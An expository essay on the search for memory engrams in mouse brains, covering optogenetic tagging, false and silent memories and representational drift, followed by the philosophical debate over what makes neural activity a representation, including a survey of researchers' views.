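Some memories last for decades, so something in the brain must last as long. In 1904 the German zoologist Richard Semon named it the *engram*. As Josselyn and Tonegawa explain in *Memory engrams* (2020), he meant a lasting but mostly hidden change that an experience leaves in living tissue. He called the process by which a cue activates the engram *ecphory*. An engram has to persist even when the memory isn't being recalled, unlike the firing of a concept cell, which lasts a second or two when a person sees or thinks of someone. Semon declined to guess what the change was made of, and thought it hopeless to try with the knowledge of his day.

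### Lashley's search

The American psychologist Karl Lashley tried to locate engrams in the brain. He trained rats to run a maze for a reward, removed part of the cortex, and tested whether they still knew the route. Rats that lost more cortex did worse, but it made no difference which part they had lost. By 1950, after more than thirty years of searching, he had not found the engram.

Lashley's result is good evidence that a rat's memory of a maze doesn't sit in one small patch of cortex, but much weaker evidence that the memory has no particular location. If the memory depended on one neuron in fifty, scattered evenly through the cortex, removing a fifth of the cortex would destroy about a fifth of those neurons wherever the surgeon cut. The damage would then depend on the size of the cut and not on its position, as Lashley found. The memory would still depend on particular cells, but a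 surgeon couldn't remove them selectively. Josselyn and Tonegawa add that rats can solve a well-learned maze in several ways, so a rat that loses one may use another. They also note that Lashley may have been cutting the wrong region for a memory of places.

Lashley's student Donald Hebb proposed that cells active together during an experience strengthen their connections and form an *assembly*. Activating part of the assembly would then reactivate the rest, and losing part of it would weaken the memory without erasing it. To test this, researchers needed a way to find and control the cells of a single assembly.

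### What would count as finding one

Josselyn and Tonegawa define engram cells as cells that a learning experience activates and changes, and that later fire again when part of the experience returns, which leads to recall. They describe four kinds of evidence:

- The cells active during learning should be active again at recall more often than chance predicts, and learning should leave a lasting change in them.
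- Silencing or killing the cells after learning should impair recall.
- Switching them on should cause recall without any natural cue.
- Creating an engram artificially should make an animal behave as if it remembered something that never happened.

For the first test, the overlap has to be compared with chance. If 3% of cells are active on each of two unrelated occasions, about 9 in every 10,000 will be active on both. In 2007 Mayford's laboratory found more overlap than chance would produce in the amygdala when mice returned to a box where they had received a shock.

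Josselyn's team ran the second test in 2009. They used a virus to make a small, random set of neurons in the amygdala more excitable, then taught mice that a tone comes before a shock. Mice that expect a shock *freeze*, or stand motionless. When the researchers killed the altered neurons, the mice no longer froze normally at the tone, though they could still learn a new fear. Killing a similar number of other neurons had no such effect. The memory had therefore come to depend on cells the researchers had picked at random. Later work suggests that neurons normally compete to join an engram and that the most excitable ones win.

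### Tagging cells and driving them with light

For the third test, researchers have to mark the cells that are active during an experience and control them days later. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, did this in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only 2–4% of the main cells are active in any one place. Their method works as follows:

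1. Neurons that have recently been very active switch on a gene called *c-fos*. The team used mice with an added piece of DNA, so that the same switch also produces a protein called tTA.
2. They injected a virus carrying the gene for channelrhodopsin, a light-sensitive channel. A cell makes the channel only if tTA binds to the DNA next to this gene.
3. The mice ate food containing doxycycline, a drug that stops tTA from binding, so no cells made the channel.
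4. The team removed the drug for two days. Any cell in the area that carried the virus and became active enough during this window made the channel.
5. They put the drug back in the food to stop further tagging.
6. Later, they shone blue light into the dentate gyrus through an optical fibre. The light opened the channels, and the tagged cells fired.

The mice first spent five days getting used to one box, with the light on some of the time. They then received shocks in a different box while the tagging window was open. Over the next five days, the team returned them to the first box, where they had never been shocked. The 12 mice froze very little with the light off and about 15% of the time with it on. Light had no such effect on 12 mice that had never received a shock, or on 12 whose tagged cells made a fluorescent protein without the channel.

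Freezing 15% of the time is modest, since mice typically freeze about 60% of the time in a box where they have been shocked. Shortening the tagging window to one day raised freezing to about 25%, and tagging and stimulating both sides of the brain raised it to about 35%.

The light might have frightened any mouse that had learned to fear something, whichever cells it activated. To test this, Liu and colleagues tagged cells while mice explored a harmless place and shocked them elsewhere with the window closed. Light then caused no significant increase in freezing. The effect therefore depended on which cells had been active with the shock. It doesn't follow that recall needs these cells, and Liu and colleagues point out that other parts of the hippocampus might bypass the dentate gyrus. (In a later experiment by Denny and colleagues, listed in *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026),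 silencing tagged cells there did reduce fear during recall.)

### A memory of something that never happened

In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) used the same method to give mice a false memory. They tagged dentate gyrus cells while mice explored box A, which was harmless. The next day, they shocked the mice in box B while using light to reactivate the tagged cells. If reactivating those cells brings back the memory of box A, the mice should link that memory to the shock.

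The mice later froze in box A, where nobody had shocked them, but not in a third box, C. The first comparison involved 8 mice with the channel and 6 without it. In a second experiment, the mice had visited both A and C before the shock, so both were familiar, and they again froze in A but not in C. In another test, mice that could move freely between two chambers avoided the one associated with the cells the team had reactivated during the shock.

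The false memory also seemed to compete with the real one. Mice that had received light during the shock froze less in box B, where the shock had happened, than mice shocked without light.

The experiment failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. Two different boxes activated sets of cells that overlapped by about 30% in CA1, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus. Ramirez and colleagues suggested that CA1 may rely more on when cells fire than on which ones fire. Another possible explanation is the flash rate. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* (2022) reports that later studies found CA1 engram cells respond better to 4 flashes a second than to the 20 that work in the dentate gyrus.

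In 2012 Mayford's laboratory had tried something similar with a drug that reactivated tagged cells across the forebrain for much longer. Those mice froze only when they were in the box where they had been shocked and the drug was also reactivating the cells tagged in the other box. Reactivating so many cells for so long seems to have produced a blend of the two places instead of a memory of one.

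### Memories that only light could recover

Researchers had long known that using drugs to stop cells from making proteins around the time of learning can cause amnesia. The usual explanation was that the synapses could not strengthen, so the brain never stored the memory properly. Tonegawa's laboratory tested this explanation in 2015 by tagging dentate gyrus cells in mice during a shock and then immediately giving some of the mice anisomycin, one of these drugs.

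The next day, the treated mice froze much less than untreated mice in the box where they had been shocked. The day after, the team put both groups in a different box and shone the light. Both groups froze, and equally often. A day later, the treated mice still froze less in the original box. Light could recover the memory as late as eight days after training. When the team blocked CA1 during the shock, which kept the mice from learning properly, light later had no effect. This suggests that the tagged cells don't simply trigger an inborn fear response.

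In untreated mice, the tagged cells had stronger synapses than their neighbours and more *spines*, the small bumps on a neuron where most excitatory synapses form. The drug removed both differences. But tagged cells in the dentate gyrus were still more likely to connect to tagged cells in CA3, the next stage of the hippocampus, than to untagged ones. *What is memory?* (2016) concludes that the pattern of connections stores the memory, while the strength of the synapses determines whether the animal can retrieve it. A *silent engram* is an engram that light can activate but natural cues cannot.

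To see how this could work, suppose ten tagged cells connect to a neuron that fires when its total input reaches 10. After normal learning, each cell contributes 2. The box activates six of them, so the total is 12 and the neuron fires. With the drug, each cell contributes only 1, so the box produces a total of 6 and the neuron doesn't fire. Light activates all ten cells at once, which brings the total to 10, and the neuron fires. The connections survive in this example, but they are too weak for an ordinary cue. We should still be careful about calling this a normal memory that the mouse can't reach, because the light may activate the cells in a way that no natural cue ever does.

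Studies of other kinds of forgetting found similar results. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023), mice that had been shocked at 17 days old froze at 63 days when light activated the cells tagged in infancy. In *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* (2022), mice no longer remembered after a day that an object had moved, but they explored it more than the other object when researchers shone light on the connections from CA3 to CA1.

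In mice bred to model early Alzheimer's disease, researchers restored the spines by stimulating the inputs to the tagged cells, and the mice then responded again to the natural cue, the box itself. This recovery is better evidence for a retrievable memory than light-driven freezing alone. Gisquet-Verrier (2022), in *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?*, notes that the wider theory of forgetting built on such results relies mainly on tagging studies and assumes that learning stores memories by strengthening synapses.

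### Cells, synapses and content

"Engram" can refer to at least three things in this research. Josselyn and Tonegawa use it for the physical changes that learning leaves, and call the cells that contain them "engram cells". Others use "engram" loosely for the cells themselves, and a phrase such as "the engram of box A" suggests the information those changes store. An experiment can identify the cells without identifying the changes in them, or identify both without showing what the animal remembers.

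The set of cells identified as an engram depends partly on the tagging method. The two-day window in Liu and colleagues' first experiment also tagged cells that were active while the mice sat in their home cages. Cutting the window to one day reduced this background tagging by at least half, and light stimulation then worked better, so some of the original "engram cells" had probably been interfering. Tagging also misses some cells that fire during an experience, because a cell must carry the virus and switch on *c-fos* to be tagged. When McHugh and colleagues recorded from CA1, most tagged cells were *place cells*, which fire in particular locations, but most place cells were not tagged. The untagged cells carried more precise information about where the mouse was. A researcher who studied only tagged cells might conclude that CA1 stores just a rough impression of a place, and miss the details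 held by other cells.

A set of tagged cells also covers only part of a memory. One team compared activity during learning with activity during recall in 409 regions of the mouse brain and found likely engram cells in many of them.

Recent studies of synapses disagree about what learning changes. *GRASPing experience-dependent protein expression signatures enriched for hippocampal engram cell synapses* (2026), a study of proteins at synapses on CA1 engram cells, cites earlier imaging in which CA3 and CA1 cells that would later join an engram were preferentially connected before learning. Learning then changed some of those synapses and added new ones. If this is right, preferential connections between engram cells aren't entirely a record of the experience. Uytiepo and colleagues, who reconstructed the same pathway with electron microscopes in 2025, found no strong preference for connections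 between cells that had been active during learning. Instead, these cells had more *multi-synaptic boutons*, swellings on a nerve fibre that each contact several spines. But Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1*, found fewer boutons of a complex kind after fear learning. The two teams may have counted different things, but for now it is hard to say that learning simply adds such boutons.

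According to WPI-IIIS, a sleep research institute at the University of Tsukuba, mice in a 2026 experiment on artificial hibernation lost more than half of the synapses in the hippocampus, and their neurons fired about 70% less. Large spines disappeared as well as small ones, though many researchers had expected large, stable spines to hold long-term memories. Yet the mice remembered as well as before, and sometimes better. Multi-synaptic boutons and clusters of engram synapses were more likely to survive.

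This makes it unlikely that a memory needs every synapse that was present after learning. It doesn't show that the surviving synapses store the memory, because nobody selectively removed them to see whether the memory disappeared. *How memories may survive hibernation* (Mackenzie, 2026) also reports that the lost connections grew back, and a mouse's memory can presumably be tested only after it wakes.

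The engram may also include astrocytes, star-shaped cells that support neurons and influence their synapses. The Transmitter's *Are parts of the memory trace found in the ‘astroengram?’* (2026) covers the case for including them. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* (2026) calls the evidence preliminary compared with that for neurons.

### Whether the experiments reveal what is stored

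A mouse that freezes under blue light is probably afraid, but freezing doesn't show what the mouse remembers. It might remember the box in detail, remember only its smell, or just feel that something bad is about to happen. Liu and colleagues could not rule out that their mice partly remembered the tone that came with the shock. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, point out that these methods use behaviour as a proxy for memory. They set aside the question of what "reads" an engram to produce an experience.

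The false-memory experiment answers part of this objection. The mice feared box A but not box C, so the reactivated cells must have been linked to something that distinguished the two boxes. But the cells may not have stored that information. Goode, Tanaka and colleagues (2020), in *An Integrated Index*, propose that hippocampal engrams act as indices for recall. A library catalogue entry can lead a reader to a particular book without containing any of the story. If the tagged cells work like this, switching them on would bring back the memory of box A even though the details were stored elsewhere.

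Philosophers have disagreed about how much the method can show. Sarah Robins argued in 2018 that its main advantage is that it separates Semon's two ideas, because researchers can act on an engram without the usual cue. They can therefore ask whether a forgetful animal has lost a memory or just can't retrieve it. Jonathan Najenson argued in 2021 that finding the vehicle of a memory, the physical thing that carries it, is different from finding its content, and that the results with light should change what researchers mean by locating an engram. These two views are compatible. The silent engram experiments are good evidence that something survives amnesia, which is Robins's point, but they provide much less evidence about what that something contains.

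The psychologist C. R. Gallistel makes a more demanding objection. Animals remember quantities, such as how long after a signal a shock arrives, so a theory of memory has to explain how a physical change stores a number. Suppose one mouse always receives a shock ten seconds after entering a box, and another after three minutes. Light might make both mice freeze, but that wouldn't show which mouse had learned which delay. Gallistel doubts that changes in synaptic strength can store such numbers and suspects that molecules inside neurons do it. He cites experiments on ferrets in which single cells in the cerebellum learned the interval between two signals, even when researchers stimulated the cells' input fibres directly. These experiments suggest that individual cells can store a duration, but they don't show which molecule is responsible or whether memories of places work the same way.

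Josselyn and Tonegawa accept part of the criticism. They write that an engram provides the physical conditions for a memory but is not yet a memory itself. They list the question of how an engram stores information as still open, and propose that the content lies in the specific pattern of connections among cells across many regions.

One experiment comes closer to specifying the content of an engram. Researchers stimulated the part of a mouse's smell system that responds to one odour, together with a pathway for reward or for something unpleasant. The mouse never smelled the odour during training, but it later approached or avoided the odour itself, depending on the pathway. The stimulation had linked the odour to a good or bad value, and the researchers predicted the behaviour correctly because they already knew which odour activates those cells. Nobody has yet examined an unfamiliar engram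 and worked out from its cells and synapses what the animal learned.

### When the cells change but the behaviour doesn't

Engram experiments usually tag cells once and test them within days or weeks. Over longer periods, many neurons change what they respond to, which is known as *representational drift*.

Driscoll, Harvey and colleagues reported a clear case of drift in 2017. Mice ran through a virtual maze and turned left or right according to a cue they had seen at the start. Many cells in the parietal cortex fired at a particular point on left-turn or right-turn runs. Over several weeks, cells gained, lost or changed these responses, although the mice kept performing the task well. Schoonover and colleagues found drift in the smell cortex of mice in 2021. A program trained to identify odours from the first day's responses did little better than chance 32 days later. Teaching the mice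 to fear an odour did not stabilise the responses, but daily exposure to an odour slowed the drift.

Some of this drift could be an artefact, since a mouse may run differently from week to week or notice a new smell in the room. In 2025 Climer, Dombeck and colleagues controlled the sights and smells of a virtual track much more tightly and still found drift in the hippocampus. More excitable cells were more stable, so a small group of stable cells might preserve some information while others change.

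A second proposal is that cells drift only in ways that don't affect the downstream neurons that read their activity. If a downstream neuron adds two cells' firing rates, the rates can change from 10 and 2 to 6 and 6 without affecting the total. Rule and colleagues tested this in 2020 on recordings from parietal cortex. The drift was much more constrained than chance would predict, but it still gradually made any fixed method of decoding the activity less accurate. The researchers calculated that downstream neurons could compensate by adjusting their synapses at a realistic rate.

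A third possibility is that the relationships between patterns stay the same. Suppose two cells fire at rates of 10 and 0 in one place and 0 and 10 in another. A month later, the cells have swapped rates. The two patterns are as different as before, but a neuron that still responds to the first cell as the signal for the first place will be wrong every time. Stable relationships therefore help only if the neurons receiving the patterns change too, or if they use the relationships instead of the individual cells.

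Others look for something stable in the brain's structure. *Do Perineuronal Nets Stabilize the Engram of a Synaptic Circuit?* (2024) proposes that very long-term memories are stored in the pattern of holes in the nets of protein and sugar that surround some neurons. Electron microscope images confirmed that synapses fill these holes, as the theory predicts, but we should also expect this if the nets simply grow around existing synapses.

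*Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (2026) reports that hippocampal activity patterns associated with the memory remained intact even though many synapses disappeared. This suggests that losing synapses is not enough to cause drift. Drift may depend on which synapses change, or on continued activity and learning, which hibernation greatly reduces.

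A memory can also come to depend on different cells. Josselyn and Tonegawa describe evidence that, in the two weeks after a shock, engram cells in a mouse's hippocampus lose spines and become silent, while initially silent cells in the prefrontal cortex gain spines and become active. The memory may also change as this happens. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* lists work in which the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus made memories less precise over time, and preventing that growth kept them precise. A mouse that freezes just as much after a month may therefore remember less about where the shock happened.

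Mace and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating the engram as a stable physical thing. They propose that it is a *causal motif*, a pattern of cause and effect that different cells and synapses could produce at different times. Their proposal would fit both drift and the shift from hippocampus to cortex, but it would also fit almost any other result unless researchers say in advance which changes would destroy the motif.

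## What makes neural activity a representation

Researchers can find the cells that a memory depends on without learning what the animal remembers. Recordings from single cells have a similar limit. A complete list of the things that make a cell fire doesn't show which of them, if any, the firing stands for. Philosophers and neuroscientists have proposed many conditions that activity must meet to represent something, and most proposals draw on three:

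- The activity carries information about the thing, so someone who knows the activity can make a better guess about the thing.
- The rest of the brain uses that information.
- The activity can be wrong about the thing.

### Information, use and error

Pressing on your closed eye makes you see patches of light, because cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as light. Their firing therefore carries information about both, but scientists say these cells represent light, not pressure. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa explain in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that only the response to light is connected to the cells' function in vision.

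Light makes cells in the retina fire, and so does pressing on the eye. If the cells' activity represents light, it is wrong when pressure causes it, but it is right if it represents "light or pressure". Any cell's activity could be counted as right if it represented whatever makes the cell fire. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, and it means that information alone can't explain how activity could be wrong.

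The usual way to explain how neural activity can be mistaken is to appeal to what the activity is for. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) gives the example of a person whose representation of a snake becomes active when she sees a piece of rope. This is a mistake if the purpose of that activity is to respond to snakes. "Function" can mean a part's causal role, which is what it contributes to a larger system, or its *teleological function*, which is the effect that explains why the part exists, often because natural selection or learning favoured it. Only teleological function can make activity mistaken, because a causal role includes everything the activity does, even making someone jump away from a rope.

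The three conditions give different results for four examples:

| Activity | Does it carry information? | Does the brain use it? | Can it be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal cells | Yes, about light and pressure | Yes, for seeing | Yes, if it stands for light |
| Motion cells in the monkey's area MT | Yes, about the direction of motion | Yes, since stimulating the cells shifts what monkeys report | Yes, if it stands for motion on the screen, because stimulation can make the cells fire without that motion |
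| The human unit that fired for the Sydney Opera House | Yes, about the building | Nobody has tested this | Yes, if it stands for the opera house, because it also fired for a temple |
| The frog's bug detectors | Yes, about small dark moving things | Probably, for catching prey | It depends on what they stand for |

Researchers can test whether the brain uses a pattern of activity by stimulating or silencing cells, but they can't test whether the activity is in error until they have decided what it stands for. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the unit's response to the temple seems to be an error too. But if the unit stood for any building of roughly that shape, the response was correct. The unit's response to the written name makes this second interpretation less likely.

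### What the frog's cell stands for

Suppose a frog snaps at a small dark pellet moving past it because its bug detectors fire as they would for a fly. This firing misrepresents the pellet if the cells represent flies or food, but it is accurate if they represent small dark moving things, even though the pellet is useless to the frog.

Neither the information in the cells' firing nor the frog's use of it settles what the cells represent. Suppose that near a pond, 95 of every 100 small dark moving things are edible insects and the other 5 are drifting seeds. The cells fire for all 100, and the frog snaps at all 100. If the cells represent small dark moving things, all 100 responses are correct. If they represent food, only 95 are. In a laboratory that uses only inedible pellets, all the responses would be correct on the first interpretation and none on the second. Both interpretations fit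 the same spikes and snaps, so recording more of them would not show which is right.

Philosophers who appeal to purpose also disagree. Ruth Millikan, who discussed the frog again in a 2024 article, argues that what a signal stands for depends on what its user needs. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught food, so in her view the cells stand for food. Karen Neander argued that the cells stand for what they evolved to respond to, which is small dark moving things. Her answer is closer to how physiologists explain the snap, since they refer to the target's size and movement, not its nutritional value. Jerry Fodor doubted that evolution could determine which description is right. If nearly all small dark moving things around a frog are edible, natural selection favours the same behaviour whichever description we use.

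The philosopher Frances Egan takes a different approach in *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, a round table hosted by Middlebrooks (2025). A long and complicated chain of causes connects the fly to the frog's tongue. On her view, saying that a cell represents a fly picks out the part of this chain that matters for explaining how frogs catch prey. A physiologist who studies the retina could therefore reasonably say the cell represents a "small dark thing", and an ecologist who studies frogs' diets could say it represents "food".

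Further experiments might narrow the choice. If a frog spat out pellets and learned to stop snapping at them, some part of the frog would be treating those snaps as mistakes. That would be some evidence that the bug detectors represent food, but the correction might come from the frog's sense of taste, and the detectors might keep firing at pellets as before.

### Information that the brain may not use

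Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue in *Decoding the Brain* that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity does not give researchers strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. Researchers often assume that it does, and Ritchie and colleagues call this assumption the *decoder's dictum*.

A researcher may be able to decode information from an animal's neurons that the animal itself can't use. Suppose three cells respond to the number of objects an animal sees, from 0 to 7. The first cell is on for 4 or more objects, the second for 2, 3, 6 or 7, and the third for any odd number. A researcher can decode the exact number by adding 4 if the first cell is on, 2 if the second is on and 1 if the third is on. Six objects turn on the first two cells, for example, which gives 4 + 2 = 6. If only the third cell connects to the rest of the brain, however, the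 animal can tell odd numbers from even ones but can't tell two objects from six.

The dictum is more plausible than this example makes it seem. Most decoders are linear, meaning that they add up weighted inputs, much as a neuron can. Information that a linear decoder can read therefore seems to be in a form that the brain could use. Researchers avoid more powerful decoders because they can extract information that the brain could not. Ritchie and colleagues reply that even a linear decoder will use any combination of inputs that separates the experimental conditions, and the brain may not use the same combination.

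In 2009 Seymour and colleagues scanned people watching moving patterns and decoded the motion with 86% accuracy from V1, but with only 65% accuracy from the human counterpart of MT. Yet most cells in that area signal the direction of motion, while fewer than half of V1 cells are sensitive to motion at all. Later work found a direction-related bias in V1 responses that shows up in scans. The MT counterpart lacks this bias, which seems to explain why the decoder did better in V1. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would probably reverse their order of importance for seeing motion.

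Failing to decode information from brain activity doesn't show that the information is absent. Dubois and colleagues could not tell from scans of a monkey's anterior face patches which face it was seeing, although single-cell recordings show that neurons there carry this information.

The form of a code is also hard to infer. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. This was possible because each decimal number corresponds to one binary number. A decoder built on one scheme can therefore succeed even if the brain uses the other.

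Decoding gives better evidence of a representation when the results are linked to behaviour. In 2007 Williams, Dang and Kanwisher scanned people while they judged shapes. They could decode a shape's category from early visual areas and from a later area, the lateral occipital cortex. In the later area, they could decode it only when people answered correctly. In the early areas, the signal was much the same whether people were right or wrong. This suggests that people's answers depended on the information in the later area.

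Ritchie and colleagues don't think that predicting behaviour is enough to show that neural activity is a representation, because a region may carry information that is only correlated with the information the brain uses. They recommend starting from a psychological model of how people make a judgement. For example, people usually take longer to decide about borderline cases, and in two studies of object categorisation, they responded faster when their brain activity was further from the decoder's boundary between the categories. A decoder relying on an irrelevant quirk of the scan would be unlikely to predict this. But several regions could show the same relationship, so researchers would still need to intervene to find out which of them affects the decision.

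### Detectors, maps and useful descriptions

In 2022 Ben Baker, Benjamin Lansdell and Konrad Kording proposed that representation in neuroscience has three aspects. Activity correlates with what it represents, it affects behaviour in a characteristic way, and that behaviour serves a goal. These correspond roughly to information, use and the purpose that makes error possible. The distinctions clarify what an experiment has established. Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from cats showed a correlation, and stimulating MT also showed an effect on behaviour. Researchers usually assume the goal, for instance that a monkey is trying to report the motion correctly to earn a reward.

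William Ramsey argued in 2007 that many of the states neuroscientists call representations are only *receptors*, which respond reliably to something and cause something else. He compared them to the firing pin of a gun. The pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and this fires the gun, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. Ramsey wanted to know what we add to an explanation when we call a state a representation instead of a cause.

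Appealing to purpose doesn't fully meet his objection. A firing pin has a purpose, and if a dropped gun goes off, the pin has moved when it shouldn't have. By that standard the pin can be in error, just as the frog's cells can. We then have to either accept that firing pins represent something or require more of a representation than a purpose and the possibility of error.

Ramsey was more willing to accept internal maps and models, because someone who uses a map relies on the match between its layout and the land. Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, sets out four widely used conditions for a *structural representation* of this kind:

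- Its parts have relations that match those of its target, as when the dot for one town lies to the left of the dot for another town further east.
- This match guides what the system does.
- It can guide the system when the target is absent, as when someone plans a journey at home.
- The system can detect errors, for example because the map keeps leading it astray.

Facchin argues that nobody has observed such a structure in the brain, whether in single cells, cortical maps or the activity of whole populations of neurons. He concentrates on two flaws. One part of a structure may match several things, as when a single dot on a map stands for both Paris and Rome. Or the structure may show a relation that doesn't hold, as when a map puts Rome north of Paris. This standard may be too strict. Facchin accepts that a map guides its user better when the match is closer, so a structure with some of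 these flaws could still be a map, though a poor one.

Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, counts both detectors and maps as representations, provided that they help to explain a system's success. On his account, the system must reliably bring about some outcome that evolution, learning or the need to survive helped to establish. A state represents the condition whose correlation or match with that state explains how the system succeeds. The frog's cells could qualify because their correlation with prey helps to explain how snapping feeds the frog.

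John Krakauer, a neurologist and neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, objected to positing representations where we don't seem to need them to explain behaviour. A chain of causes from a frog's retina to its tongue does seem enough to explain a single snap. Shea's account is more useful for explaining why snapping usually works, which we can't do without mentioning what is in front of the frog.

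Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, asks whether representations help to explain anything in cognitive science or are "merely colorful commentary". Egan takes a position between these two. She thinks neuroscientists' explanations are causal, and that talk of representation is an interpretation added for practical reasons. This interpretation connects a mechanism to the ability researchers want to explain, such as picking up a coffee cup without knocking it over, and lets them describe a state as accurate or inaccurate. Researchers who study digestion don't need to talk this way because they aren't trying to explain how an organ gets something right.

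Edouard Machery, one of the two philosophers who surveyed researchers, objected during the round table that accuracy matters within neuroscience too. For example, some models of vision compare the brain's estimate of a colour with the best possible estimate from the same evidence. Egan replied that explaining why a process works well is different from saying that a state within it is true or false.

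In 2019, Romain Brette made three main arguments against a closely related idea, the metaphor of a neural code. First, the meaning of a spike count depends on details of the experiment that the count doesn't include. For example, the count from a cell that prefers vertical lines indicates a line's angle only if we already know the contrast. Second, a code is informative only to someone who knows what its symbols refer to, and the brain can't observe the world except through those symbols. Third, a code suggests a one-way chain from stimulus to response, whereas spikes lead to actions that change what the senses receive next.

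The first argument is strong against claims about single cells but weaker against claims about populations, since other cells can supply the missing contrast. David Barack and Andrew Jaegle replied to Brette that scientists can legitimately study one part of a causal system at a time, even when the system contains loops. The second argument is harder to answer with recordings. Shea and others try to answer it with accounts based on use, in which the meaning of neural activity depends on what the activity helps the animal do, so no part of the brain has to look that meaning up.

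*What are we talking about?*, an essay in The Transmitter by Fallon, Ryan and colleagues, lists Brette among those who want to eliminate the term "representation", but Facchin cites him to support the idea that animals need internal models. Brette's article gives some support to both readings, because he rejected neural codes partly on the grounds that they can't represent the relations an internal model needs.

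### A survey of 736 researchers

Favela and Machery surveyed scientists to find out which of these conditions they apply. They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised the survey online. In all, 736 people completed it, but Favela and Machery excluded some, such as those who could not say what the survey was about or who gave the same answer throughout. About 520 seem to have remained in the main analysis, judging by the reported statistics.

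Each participant read four scenarios about brain activity and faces and rated the same six descriptions in each, from causal ones such as "responding to" to "representing". Apart from the comparison between a single neuron and a brain area, the scenarios came close to the three conditions:

- One scenario varied how selective the activity was. Some participants read about an area that responded only to faces, and others about one that also responded to houses. Psychologists were more willing to say that the selective area represented faces, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Among neuroscientists the difference was about 0.1 and not statistically significant.
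- Another scenario varied use. Some participants learned only that the area's activity correlated with faces, while others also learned that it belonged to a network for recognising them. Favela and Machery found no evidence that this affected ratings of "representing".
- The last scenario tested error. An area that responds to faces also responded, once, to a house, and participants rated whether this was a mistake, including whether the area misrepresented the house.

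Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would agree that the area's response was a mistake. On average, neuroscientists and psychologists disagreed that it was. Philosophers were less reluctant to call it a mistake.

*The Untenable Status Quo*, a 2022 preprint, calls the concept of representation unclear because scientists seem to have no firm view of what makes activity a representation or what follows if it is one. It also calls the concept confused because scientists don't seem to distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke. The published article says only that the concept may be imprecise.

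The analysis appears to treat each person's six ratings as independent, but people who give one high rating may tend to give others. Small differences between groups could therefore be less certain than they look. This problem doesn't affect the main pattern, that scientists readily accepted causal descriptions and were neutral about representational ones.

### Other ways to read the answers

The result on error is probably the easiest to question. In a comment on Favela and Machery's *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”*, a reader suggested that scientists might want to know much more about what a brain area does before saying it has made a mistake. Favela and Machery accepted that their data could not rule this out, but noted that the area in the scenario is well known for its role in seeing faces. The scenario also seems to leave out whether the person saw a face, which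 is important because one response to a house could be random variation. Scientists might have answered differently about the Opera House unit, which fired when the patient had mistaken one building for another.

In *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, Baker thinks the question about use needs more work, because participants learned that the area contributed to a network but not that evolution or learning had given it a purpose. He suggests comparing activity in a small process found in one species with activity in a large, ancient process, where participants would be more likely to assume a purpose.

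Other critics question what the survey can show about scientific practice. Andrew Richmond (2023), a philosopher, argues in a commentary that concepts do more than sort things into kinds. Engineers would probably hesitate if asked whether traffic is a fluid, but they still model it with fluid mechanics because the comparison gives them useful equations. Similarly, the concept of representation could help scientists build models even if they can't say which brain activity is a representation. Richmond would test this by asking what scientists can predict or explain once they describe activity as a representation.

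This is a good objection to concluding from the survey that the concept should be dropped or reformed. But many papers use the word "representation" to classify neural activity, for example by reporting that one area represents a stimulus and another doesn't. The survey is directly relevant to those claims.

Krakauer and Machery disagreed about whether scientists distinguish "representing" from "responding to" at all. Machery pointed out that participants treated the two differently. Krakauer replied that the questions made them notice a distinction they ignore in everyday work, where they often use "represents" for a correlation. Richmond similarly suggests that scientists may become more careful when philosophers are asking. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but a study of how scientists use "represents" in published papers would avoid any effect of the questioning.

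### What to do with an unclear concept

To sharpen the concept, Baker would keep "representation" for cases where researchers have evidence, or at least agreed assumptions, about purpose and possible error, and use causal terms for everything else. This could help settle some disputes. For instance, brain areas that control movement sometimes become active when people think about the meaning of a word such as "kick", and researchers disagree about whether this activity is part of the concept or a side effect.

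Machery used to favour this approach but now doubts that it works. He has looked for cases where scientists adopted a philosopher's improved definition and kept to it, and has found very few. Rosa Cao, a philosopher at Stanford University who trained in neuroscience, mentioned temperature as a successful case. But scientists reformed that concept themselves, and Machery noted that the reform took hundreds of years.

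Luis Favela, Machery's co-author, would rather drop the term "representation", as chemists dropped "phlogiston", a substance that burning things were once thought to release. Scientists in the survey were already comfortable with causal and informational descriptions, and some explanations need nothing more. Fallon, Ryan and colleagues give the example of a *central pattern generator*, a circuit that produces the rhythm of walking without an explicit representation of a leg. Inês Hipólito, in *Representation crisis* (2024), interprets the survey through embodied cognitive science, which explains thought through the whole person and their culture. She keeps "mental representations" for meanings that people develop over their lives, and does not treat neural processes as computations.

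Dropping the word "representation" would remove some empty claims, but also a convenient way to say that a process got something right or wrong. If a person mistook a temple for the opera house, scientists could still describe all the causes involved, but a reader might find it harder to see why the result was a mistake.

A third proposal, from Fallon, Ryan and colleagues, is to catalogue the senses of "representation", from any correlation between activity and a stimulus to a distinct state with abstract content that can become active without its original cause. Scientists could then say which sense they mean without assuming that anything in the brain fits the strongest one. Cao supports this approach because fields have different purposes. In her view, the harm comes when someone finds a representation in one sense and claims to have explained one in another.

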